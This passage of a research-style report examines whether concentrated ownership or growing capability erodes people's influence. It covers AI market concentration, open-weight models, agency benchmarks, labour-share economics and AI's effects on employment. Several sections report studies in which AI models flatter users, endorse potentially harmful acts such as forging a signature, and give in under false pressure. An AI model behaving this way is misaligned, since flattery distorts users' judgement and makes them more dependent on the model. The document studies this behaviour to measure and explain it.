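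A highly profitable company with weak rivals and no lawsuits would provide a cleaner test. The investigator would need the company's own estimate of what the improvement cost, made before managers decided whether to keep it. She should also measure the product's behaviour, because a company can keep a feature's name while weakening what it does. For ChatGPT, she would give every default version since April 2025 the same flattery test and compare the scores with OpenAI's figures for how often people returned.

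## Separating concentrated ownership from capability at the AI frontier

A handful of companies own the most capable AI systems, which is why many people blame the whole industry for their loss of influence. If people lose influence while ownership becomes more concentrated and systems become more capable, the timing alone won't show which change is responsible.

### Why capability and concentration rise together

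Few organisations can afford to train a leading model. The hyperscalers, which run the largest cloud data centres, have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research institute that tracks AI, projects that they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. That money pays for serving customers as well as training models, but a company without such data centres has to rent them to train a leading model.

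Revenue from a successful model then helps pay for the next one. According to Epoch AI, growth in revenue and funding has let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world's total has grown, although the leading developers still don't use most of that total.

An investigator therefore has at least four causal paths to consider:

- Concentrated ownership leaves people with fewer alternatives, so they can't easily leave or bargain.
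- A more capable system does work that used to give people leverage.
- A dominant owner has more money to train a more capable system.
- A more capable system wins customers, which makes its owner more dominant.

Because of the last two paths, holding one factor fixed can hide part of the other's effect. Suppose each extra percentage point of market share directly reduces people's influence by 0.2 points, and each extra point of capability reduces it by 0.6. A company gains 10 points of market share and uses the profits to train a model that is 5 points more capable. People lose 5 points of influence, 2 directly from the higher share and 3 from the better model, but a researcher who holds capability fixed will find only the first 2 points.

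Now suppose another company discovers a better training method, which makes its model 5 points more capable and so raises its market share by 5 points. People lose 3 points of influence through the better model and 1 through the higher share. A researcher who holds market share fixed will find only the 3-point loss.

At the AI frontier, concentrated ownership and capability can each increase the other, so the order of events matters. In the earlier example of cooperatives choosing their own software, the effect ran only from owner to design. To estimate the full effect of concentration, an investigator could record market shares before companies start training, without adjusting for their models' later capability. She should still adjust for anything earlier that raised both concentration and capability, such as an investment boom.

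### How concentrated is AI?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every company's squared percentage share of a market. For shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, it is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100, or 2,250. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies with equal shares score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

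Market concentration in AI varies by layer. By most estimates, Nvidia accounts for at least 60% of AI chips, measured by computing power. That share alone adds at least 3,600 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Ownership of those chips is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google has about 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed. If the other four companies split the remaining 46% equally, the five contribute about 1,150 to the index. An unequal split would raise that figure.

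The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated how businesses divided their spending on models in 2025, though its figures need some caution because it has invested in Anthropic. For applications, Similarweb estimated visits to chatbot websites in January 2026.

| Layer | Largest shares | Minimum index |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, by designer | Nvidia 60% or more | 3,600 |
| Computing power, by owner | Google about 25%, four other companies about 46% together | 1,150 |
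| Models, by business spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
| Applications, by visits to chatbot sites | ChatGPT about 64%, Gemini about 21% | 4,500 |

These figures measure different things at different times, so the ranking is rough. Owning computing power also isn't the same as using it. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its chips between its own AI research, other internal work and outside customers.

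The investigator should choose the layer where people would lose their influence. For the ride-hailing driver, that is probably the local market for rides. If two apps split that market 70 to 30, the index is 5,800, regardless of how many companies make chips. For a hospital that can't find another supplier for its diagnostic model, the model layer matters more.

### What a regression can separate

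With enough cases, an investigator could estimate the two effects using a regression:

Influence = a + b × concentration + c × capability + error

Here b is the change in influence for each extra unit of concentration when capability stays the same, and c is the change for each extra unit of capability when concentration stays the same. b should be negative if concentrated ownership erodes influence, and positive if the competition explanation is right. If more capable systems displace people no matter who owns them, c will be negative.

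The estimates become imprecise when concentration and capability rise together. If their correlation is 0.95, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so the investigator needs roughly ten times as many cases for the same precision. A study that would have needed 50 cases needs more than 500, and there are fewer than 500 developers of leading models.

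The same data can still show quite precisely what happens when ownership concentration and capability rise together. That may be enough for a government deciding whether to worry, but one choosing between breaking up companies and limiting what their systems are allowed to do needs to know the effect of each factor separately.

Extra cases also won't help much if they all follow the same pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. In its May 2026 table, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta each have a model above 155, but no model at that level belongs to a cooperative or to thousands of small owners. A regression would therefore have to extrapolate the effect of dispersed ownership at high capability from its effect among weaker systems. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, owners start to bypass people only once a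 system can replace those people.

Choosing which cases to compare is also difficult. A market has only one concentration index at any given time, so comparing models sold in it within one year can't show the effect of concentration. Comparing different years doesn't isolate that effect either, because capability rises too. One alternative is to compare industries that use the same model, perhaps one with two software suppliers and another with fifty. Capability would then be nearly constant, but the industries might differ in their unions, regulations or tasks.

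### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run or modify it. The leading closed models are available only through their developers or approved partners. If an open model is as capable as a closed one, an investigator can compare them while holding capability roughly fixed.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

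For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Flash had scored 150.9 four months earlier. The margins of error are wide, about 148 to 159 for Kimi and 144 to 158 for Gemini, so the two models may be less closely matched than they appear.

Models with the same overall score can still differ on a particular skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and in September that they were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An investigator studying software that decides who gets a loan should match the models on that task.

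Open models can also lag closed ones by only a few months and still be much less capable than the best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. If owners gain power over people mainly by having the most capable model, matching each open model with an older closed one leaves out the lead that gives them that power.

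The comparison also does not control for the developer. Moonshot chose Kimi's training data and which answers to reward, so a difference between Kimi and Gemini could come from the two companies' training methods rather than from open access. A hospital that downloads Kimi can write new instructions or retrain it, but the hospital starts with a model whose behavior Moonshot has already shaped.

Developers also sometimes train open models on answers from closed ones. If Kimi and a closed model flattered users equally, Moonshot might have copied the other company's choices, so the similarity would not by itself show that flattery results from the technology under any owner.

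Open access to a model also doesn't disperse ownership of the other things needed to use it. Few people have computers that can run the largest open models, so most users rely on a hosting company, which may rent from one of the five large owners of computing power. Some hosts also run a model less accurately to save money, which would make an open model seem less capable than it is.

### Switzerland's public model

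Public institutions can also train a model themselves. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a language model built by Swiss institutions, including the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. This changes who trained the model as well as who may run it, whereas a commercial open-weight release changes only who may run it.

Apertus is much less capable than the leading commercial models, so comparing it with GPT-5 would again mix the effects of ownership with those of capability. An older commercial model of similar size would be a fairer comparison. Meta's Llama 3 family, for example, includes a model with 70 billion parameters, the same number as the larger version of Apertus.

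Even then, developers differ in resources. A company with a popular chatbot can train on its users' ratings, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update that flattered people. If Apertus flattered people less, the reason might be its developers' public purpose or their lack of such ratings. Public control of Apertus is also limited, because a Swiss resident can download the model but has no vote on how the universities train the next version.

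### One model under different operators

An investigator can hold the model and its developer fixed by looking for several operators of the same model. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the developer may have no operational control over the computing power such products use. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only 20% of the revenue from them as its own, so the company running a product had more to gain from its success than OpenAI did.

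If Microsoft's product and ChatGPT ran the same version of a model, and users kept more influence in Microsoft's product, the model couldn't be the cause of the difference. The cause might be the two companies' interests, but it might also be their customers, since many people use Microsoft's product at work, where an employer has chosen the settings.

An experiment can remove the difference in customers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions, which used the same underlying model with different instructions. One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the opposite.

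After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

An operator can therefore change people's judgement without retraining the model, and it may win repeat visits by flattering them. But neither version was neutral, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people doubt themselves, and the experiment doesn't show how much flattery alone moved them. The experiment also didn't vary who owned the operator. Testing the effect of ownership would require giving the model to, say, a company and a cooperative and letting each write its own instructions.

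### What HumanAgencyBench found

Researchers have made a first attempt to find out whether a model's owner, openness or capability matters by comparing many developers' models. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta in *HumanAgencyBench*, which covers six behaviours they think support people's ability to shape their own future. For example, one set of tests asks a model to make an important life decision for the user. Models score higher if they leave the decision to the user.

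GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and filtered them, leaving 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each answer by starting at 10 and deducting points. To check the grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58. One person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, so people disagreed a good deal about what supports human influence.

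Anthropic's models had the highest average overall score, 42 out of 100, and Meta's had the lowest, 29. But scores differed more within a company, ranging from 22 to 55 for Anthropic's models and from 18 to 53 for OpenAI's. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 22% of the variation in overall scores. Five random groups of the same sizes would account for about 17% on average, so the overall scores provide almost no evidence that the developer matters.

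Sturgeon and colleagues report statistically significant differences between developers on every behaviour. But as with the hourly readings of TikTok videos, hundreds of answers from the same few models can't show that a company's next model would differ in the same way.

Some developers do stand out on single behaviours. Anthropic's models averaged 60% for leaving important decisions to the user, while xAI's averaged 18%. But xAI's models averaged 52% for respecting a user's unusual values instead of steering her towards conventional ones, compared with 25% for Anthropic's. Whether a company seems to support human influence therefore depends on which behaviour the investigator measures.

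The effect of openness on scores is impossible to judge from these results because all three open-weight models came from Meta. They averaged 29, against 36 for the closed models, but might have scored the same if Meta had kept them closed.

Capability does slightly better as an explanation. Ten of the 25 models also appear in Epoch AI's table, and the correlation between their capability scores there and their HumanAgencyBench scores is 0.30. With so few models, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative correlation to a strong positive one. Three of the ten, o3, o4-mini and Grok 4, had capability scores of about 147 but scored 35, 24 and 43 on HumanAgencyBench. Both o3 and o4-mini belong to OpenAI.

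The newest models did better overall, but not on everything:

| Behaviour | Five models released from May 2025 | Other 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 70% | 13% |
| Corrects misinformation | 75% | 31% |
| Encourages learning | 45% | 30% |
| Respects unusual values | 44% | 42% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 42% | 39% |
| Keeps social boundaries | 16% | 37% |

The last row measures whether a model declines to replace a person as the user's partner or adviser. Anthropic's three Claude 3.5 models scored between 89% and 94%, but its Claude 4 models scored between 13% and 24%. The earlier models could already do this, so a lack of capability can't explain the fall, and the company's ownership hadn't changed much. The most likely cause is a change in training, though the results don't show why Anthropic made it.

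These scores measure how models answer single English messages written by another model. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating them as a leaderboard or an objective measure of human agency. A model might ask good questions even if its user has no way to change how the company runs it.

### Flattery in 11 models

Cheng and colleagues also compared how often people and 11 models approved of what a user had done. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. A language model labelled each reply, and the researchers calculated the share of approvals among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

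Models approved of users in about 87% of the requests for advice, compared with 39% for people. Models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and approved of 47% of the harmful acts. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, therefore seems to mean 49 percentage points. In relative terms, models approved of users in the advice requests more than twice as often as people did.

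The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives separate results for each model. For potentially harmful acts, they were:

| Developer | Access | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | GPT-4o 67%, GPT-5 57% |
| Anthropic | Closed | Claude Sonnet 3.7 29% |
| Google | Closed | Gemini 1.5 Flash 25% |
| Meta | Open | Llama 4 Scout 70%, Llama 3 8B 59%, Llama 3.3 70B 57% |
| DeepSeek | Open | DeepSeek-V3 71% |
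| Mistral | Open | Mistral Small 24B 40%, Mistral 7B 24% |
| Alibaba | Open | Qwen2.5 7B 22% |

Openness explains little, since the open models averaged 49% and the closed ones 45%. Capability doesn't explain much either. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B are both small, yet one approved of 22% of the acts and the other 59%. The developer looks more important, because models from the same company were within 16 points of each other, while the range across all models was 49 points. But only three developers had more than one model in the study.

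The ranking also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude replies without an explicit verdict. These made up 92% of GPT-5's replies, so its 57% approval rate comes from the other 8%. By this measure, GPT-5 approved more than twice as often as Gemini. As a share of all replies, however, GPT-5 explicitly approved 4.4% of the time and Gemini 9.1%. An investigator could therefore support or reject the hypothesis that OpenAI's commercial aims made GPT-5 more flattering than Gemini by changing the denominator.

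### Results from newer models

Researchers have disagreed about whether more capable models flatter people more. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding by Perez and others that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that this result did not hold for OpenAI's base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. It also cites a study of 17 models in which that later training increased flattery, while greater size and training in reasoning made models more resistant. If that is right, developers' choices increase flattery while greater capability reduces it.

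If capability had a strong effect in either direction, flattery should have changed noticeably as models improved. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The first few models were moderately less flattering than later ones, but there has been no statistically significant trend since 2024. Capability rose a great deal in that time, so it seems unlikely to have a large effect by itself, although developers may have been working to reduce flattery at the same time.

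*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models from the same company, OpenAI. Under false pressure, o3 gave in 18% of the time and the less capable GPT-4.1 13%. But the lower rate doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 was more independent, because it was already so inclined to accept claims as true that it had little room to give in further.

Old tests create a similar problem. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that newer models scored at or near 0% on an established test of flattery, but another test still found a good deal of it in one of them. An investigator who used only the first test might wrongly conclude that greater capability had eliminated flattery, when the test just no longer detected it.

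The most recent comparison, *FIGS* (2026), tested eight models in longer conversations. It checked for flattery in 390 scenarios and for unwarranted coldness in another 110, where the user deserved support. Grok 4.6 flattered users least but was cold in 26.4% of those 110 scenarios, compared with at most 5.5% for each of the other seven models. A researcher who measured only flattery would therefore give Grok's developer, xAI, too much credit.

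An instruction to stick to the facts reduced flattery in all eight models, which again suggests that operators have considerable control over flattery. The instruction also made every model colder except Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, but we can't tell from one model whether openness had anything to do with the difference.

None of these studies varied the concentration of ownership, and most compared models without comparing operators. A more informative test would give one open model to several hosts with different owners, such as a large cloud company, a public university and a cooperative. Each host would write its own instructions for the model, and researchers would randomly assign similar users to the hosts. They could repeat the test with a less capable version of the same model. If users kept more influence under the cooperative with both versions, ownership of the operator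 would matter at two levels of capability, although the model's developer would be the same throughout.

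## Workers' share of income: automation or market power

Workers' share of national income fell in the United States and elsewhere while machines improved and large firms grew. Economists have tried for decades to establish which change was responsible. Their work is the most developed attempt to separate a technological cause from an ownership cause.

The labour share is what workers earn, including benefits, divided by all the income an economy produces. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022), a review of the evidence, reports that the main official US measure has fallen by about 8 percentage points from its 1950s peak, dropping sharply after 2000. In a shorter column, Grossman and Oberfield put the share at about 56% in 2013 and 58% in 2020.

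Part of the fall in workers' share may be an accounting effect. A self-employed shopkeeper's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her shop, and statisticians have to estimate the split. Elsby and others (2013) attributed about a third of the apparent US decline to the official method of estimating this split, so that third doesn't reflect any loss of influence.

### Why income captures only part of economic influence

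Kulveit and colleagues think people have leverage over an economy that needs their work and spending. The labour share roughly indicates how much the economy needs them, but pay can rise while the share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would lower the labour share and raise average wages.

Suppose an economy's income grows from 100 to 130 while the labour share falls from 65% to 55%. Workers' income rises from 65 to 71.5, so they can buy more. But owners' income rises from 35 to 58.5, which gives them far more to spend on lobbying, so workers have probably lost influence.

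The labour share also counts a chief executive's salary and a driver's wages as the same kind of income. If managers' total pay rose by as much as drivers' total pay fell, the share wouldn't change. It also doesn't measure whether workers have any say over the rules they work under.

### Where the two accounts differ

Income that doesn't go to workers has two parts. One is the normal return on capital, meaning what investors require for paying for machines and buildings. The other is extra profit, which a firm can earn if it has the market power to charge well above its costs. The labour share is therefore:

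Labour share = workers' share of costs × (1 − extra profit's share of income)

Automation lowers the first term and market power lowers the second. In this invented example, either change costs workers about 5 points:

| | Workers | Normal return on capital | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 66.5% | 28.5% | 5% |
| After automation cuts workers' share of costs from 70% to 65% | 61.75% | 33.25% | 5% |
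| After extra profit rises from 5% to 12% | 61.6% | 26.4% | 12% |

The labour share alone can't distinguish the two causes, but the normal return on capital rises in one case and falls in the other.

The accounts also predict different patterns across places and industries. Workers should lose most where machines can do many of their tasks if automation is responsible, and in industries that a few firms have come to dominate if market power is responsible.

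### Robots and local labour markets

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a set of tasks. A robot that takes over a task displaces the worker who did it. It also lowers costs, so the firm may expand and hire people for other tasks. The net effect on workers depends on whether the displacement or the new hiring is larger.

In a 2020 paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured robots' effect on employment and wages by comparing American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how heavily those industries used robots in Europe. Using European figures reduces the risk of mistaking local troubles for an effect of robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Grossman and Oberfield note that exposure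 to other equipment, including computers, had the opposite pattern.

Acemoglu and Restrepo had no figures for the labour share in each zone. Researchers in Germany did, and found that the labour share fell in areas more exposed to robots, relative to other areas, although total employment didn't. In France, firms that adopted robots took on more workers but paid them a smaller share of revenue. An investigator who counted only jobs would have missed the change in both countries.

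Regional comparisons also leave out anything robots did to wages everywhere, a weakness Grossman and Oberfield consider serious. They show only which regions did worse than others. Suppose the labour share falls by 4 points in regions with many robots and by 1 point elsewhere, so the estimated effect is 3 points. The estimate would also be 3 points if the share fell by 1 point in the regions with many robots and rose by 2 elsewhere, although the national share might then have risen.

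### Profits and dominant firms

Simcha Barkai tried to measure extra profit directly. Firms own most of their machines, so there is no recorded rent for them. Barkai instead estimated the rent by multiplying the value of the capital by the return investors would require, based on company bond and share returns and an allowance for wear. By this estimate, capital's share of US business income fell by 22% between 1984 and 2014, while extra profit rose by 13.5 percentage points. This pattern matches the market-power row of the table. Barkai also found that the labour share fell more in industries that had become more concentrated.

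The result depends heavily on the estimated return. Karabarbounis and Neiman objected that similar calculations give higher profits before interest rates rose in the late 1970s than today, which doesn't fit steadily growing monopoly. If statisticians miss some of a firm's intangible assets, such as designs, the normal return on those assets will look like extra profit.

David Autor and co-authors gave a different account in 2020, based on "superstar firms". Suppose one firm pays 50% of its income to workers and has 30% of the market, while its rivals pay 70%. The industry's labour share is 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70, or 64%. If the first firm's market share doubles to 60%, the labour share falls to 58%, even though each firm still pays workers the same share of its income.

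"The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms" found, as Barkai did, that the labour share fell more in US industries that became more concentrated. But those industries also had faster growth in productivity and patents, so the dominant firms may have grown by using technology well. A study of American factories from 1967 to 2012 partly supports this account. The labour share rose in the typical factory while it fell in manufacturing as a whole. But in the factories that came to dominate, the labour share fell as they grew, rather than being low all along.

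This work only partly supports the ownership explanation. Large firms pay a smaller share of their income to workers, but breaking one up might not restore that share if the firm grew because of its technology.

### How researchers explained the fall several times over

Grossman and Oberfield warn that the published explanations for the fall in workers' share of income together account for three or four times the actual fall. Besides automation and market power, these explanations include trade with China, weaker unions, ageing and changes in education.

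One reason is that researchers measure the same chain of causes at different points. In the table's example, suppose cheaper computing leads firms to automate and also helps the largest ones dominate their markets. The labour share falls by 9.3 points to 0.65 × 0.88, or 57.2%. One study attributes 4.75 points to automation, another attributes 4.9 to extra profit, and a third attributes all 9.3 to cheaper computing. Each estimate is correct for the question its study asked, but the three add up to about 19 points, about twice the actual drop.

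The other reason is that economists, who wanted to explain a decline, may have dropped ideas that predicted a rise. If some forces pushed the labour share up, the downward forces must add up to more than the net fall. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power might well both be responsible.

The same mistake is easy to make with lost influence. Suppose drivers' influence falls by 15 points, and separate studies attribute 10 points to opaque software and 12 to the company's investors. Both estimates may be right if the investors ordered the software. Before adding them, an investigator should check whether one cause worked through the other and estimate the effect of removing both at once. She should also look for anything that increased drivers' influence over the same period, such as a new union, because the harmful causes could then have reduced it by more than 15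 points in total.

### Estimating the causes together

Some later studies consider technology and power in the same analysis. *Back to the Surplus* (2022) uses a model of the US economy fitted to 1978–1983. To test automation, the paper sets the rate of automation to its 1996–2001 level and holds everything else fixed. It tests weaker labour institutions, such as a loss of bargaining power, in the same way.

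In the model, weaker bargaining power for workers broadly reproduced the trends in the labour share, returns on capital and unemployment, but it fitted some other trends poorly. Faster automation could plausibly explain the fall in the labour share and the rises in investment and in capital's share of costs. Because either cause could have lowered the labour share, only the other trends help to distinguish them, and the answer still depends on how well the model describes the economy.

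*Minimum Wages, Firm Size Distribution, and the Labor Share* (2025) cites work in which Harrison used millions of company records and found that technological change was the most important cause of the decline in workers' share of income, and market power a smaller one. This supports the technological explanation but doesn't rule out owners' choices, because owners decide which technology to buy.

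Firms can have market power over workers as well as customers. *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?* (2025) estimates both kinds separately for Indian car manufacturing. For permanent blue-collar workers, a 10% increase in the firm's power to charge above cost reduced their share of income by 2%, while a 10% increase in its power to hold down wages reduced it by 20%. For temporary workers, the figures were 3.5% and 15%.

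If this holds elsewhere, an investigator should check whether workers can find another employer before she looks at the firm's share of sales. The evidence comes from only one industry, though, and Grossman and Oberfield cite several studies finding that local US labour markets became less concentrated in recent decades. Employers in these markets have considerable power over wages, but it isn't clear that this power has grown.

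### The same chatbots in Denmark and the United States

Most of this evidence predates generative AI, which offers a new comparison. ChatGPT reached Danish and American workplaces at the same time, so AI capability was roughly the same in both countries, but their labour institutions differed. Similar workers should fare similarly in both countries if the technology alone determines what happens to them, and differently if unions and labour law affect how employers use it. The comparison doesn't test whether it matters who owns the chatbots, because the same American companies supply both countries.

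Most Danish workers belong to a union, compared with about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States. But Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, describe Danish hiring and firing costs as low and similar to American ones. Denmark therefore differs less from the United States than its reputation for protecting workers suggests.

In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software development, journalism and office work. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar workers who didn't use them, before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an effect above 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every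 day.

Chatbots did give some workers new tasks, such as checking AI output. About 17% of users whose employers promoted the technology had taken on new tasks because of it, compared with about 8% of users whose employers did nothing. These figures don't show whether workers had any say over the new tasks, which would be closer to a measure of influence.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study American employment using records from the payroll company ADP. In their August 2026 update, which covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, they found no widespread loss of jobs. But between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than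 if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and base pay changed little.

It is tempting to conclude that Danish institutions protected workers from what happened to young Americans, but the studies measured different things:

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Earnings and hours | Number of people employed |
| Main group | Workers of all ages in 11 exposed occupations | Workers aged 22 to 25 |
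| Comparison | Chatbot adopters and non-adopters | More and less exposed occupations |
| Data end in | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Main result | No average effect above 2% | 19% employment gap |

Denmark also had a decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces encouraging chatbot use weren't driving the decline, because employment changed no differently there than elsewhere. Suppose young people's employment in exposed occupations falls by 10% both at employers that adopt chatbots and at those that don't, while it holds steady in other occupations. Comparing employers would show no effect even though comparing occupations would show a 10% gap, so both studies could be right.

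The Danish pattern could mean that something other than AI reduced hiring. It could also mean that employers without chatbots stopped hiring because they expected to need fewer people, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict. Employers that were already growing may also have been more likely to adopt chatbots, which could hide some job losses.

### Is AI responsible for the American gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the 19% gap, and other researchers have proposed different explanations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and employment. Frank and others found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT's release.

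The payroll data give little support to the first two explanations. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for interest rates left that figure almost unchanged, although the adjustment may not capture office work well. Adjusting for remote work lowered it only to between 15 and 17 points.

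The earlier deterioration is harder to dismiss. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then declined, returning to roughly their 2018–2019 position by November 2022. A return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years.

Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, halving the gap from 18 points to 9. If the pandemic harmed students' education, the smaller figure is fairer. But chatbots may replace the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, just as holding design fixed removes part of the effect of ownership.

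The gap may also be smaller nationally than in the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the payroll data but by 2.2 points in a national survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the difference in other sectors.

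Other studies support the direction of the result. Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in US government records. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have also found reduced hiring of young, exposed workers in Britain. A decline in three countries suggests a shared cause, which could be AI or an economic shock.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues classified occupations by whether people mostly asked Claude to do tasks for them or to help them do the tasks. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people commonly had Claude do the task, but there was no similar fall where they commonly asked for help. The same model can therefore accompany different employment outcomes. Employers' choices might explain the difference, or it might just be easier to hand over a whole task in some occupations than in others.

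### What a matched comparison would need

A researcher could make the two countries comparable by following 22- to 25-year-olds in the same occupations over the same months, and counting both employment and new hires. The data would need to cover each whole country, or at least the same kinds of firm in both. In each country, the researcher should compare occupations by their exposure to AI and employers by their adoption of it, because either comparison can miss an effect that appears in the other.

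The US and Danish results cover different periods, which affects the comparison. The US payroll gap between the most and least exposed occupations averaged 13.2 points over the Danish study's period and has since grown to about 20. Danish figures for 2025 and 2026 might also show a larger gap.

Even a perfect match would leave only two countries, which differ in their industries and education as well as their unions. Suppose the gap grew by 13 points in the United States and by 5 in Denmark. Institutions might explain all 8 points of the difference or none. Adding more countries would help, but the researcher could learn more by also comparing workplaces within each country where staff had negotiated how their employer would use chatbots with those where managers decided alone. If young people doing similar work with the same chatbot kept their jobs more often under negotiated rules, the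 technology alone couldn't explain the losses at the other workplaces.

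## Testing whether rules about design change outcomes

A design mandate is a legal rule that requires or forbids a feature of a system, such as human review or a feed without profiling. Employers who agree to negotiate over chatbots may already differ from those who refuse, but a mandate applies to both. An investigator usually learns more from how a mandate fails than from its success, which does little to show whether design or ownership is eroding human influence.

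### Where a mandate can fail

A mandate changes people's influence only if the rule applies to the operator, the operator complies, its system changes, and the change gives people more say. The process can break down at any of these steps:

| What the investigator finds | What this favours |
|---|---|
| The rule never covered the operator's system | Neither explanation, because nobody has tested the feature |
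| The operator rearranges its business to escape the rule | Ownership, or competition if rivals outside the rule are taking its customers |
| Nobody enforces the rule or uses the new right | Neither explanation |
| The operator complies but adds another control that restores what it lost | Ownership, or competition if its profit margins are thin |
| The operator complies fully and people's influence stays the same | The missing feature was not the cause |
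| People's influence rises and stays higher | Design is a usable lever, but owners may still have chosen the old design for their own gain |

An investigator who calls a new control a substitute has to show that it restores what the operator gained from the old one. Suppose a law stops a ride-hailing company from penalising drivers who refuse trips, and refusals rise from 5% to 20%. The company then reserves its best-paid trips for drivers who rarely refuse, and refusals fall back to 6%. The new policy is a substitute for the penalty because it restores nearly all the control the company lost.

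A law can change average results only slightly even when the design it requires has a large effect. Suppose making software easy to override adds 15 points to drivers' influence at any company that does it. A law requiring this covers half of all companies, 40% of those comply, and half of those that comply actually change their software. Only 10% of all companies have then changed their software, so drivers' average influence rises by 1.5 points. Dividing 1.5 by 0.10 recovers the 15-point effect, provided the law affected drivers in no other way.

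### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use it (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

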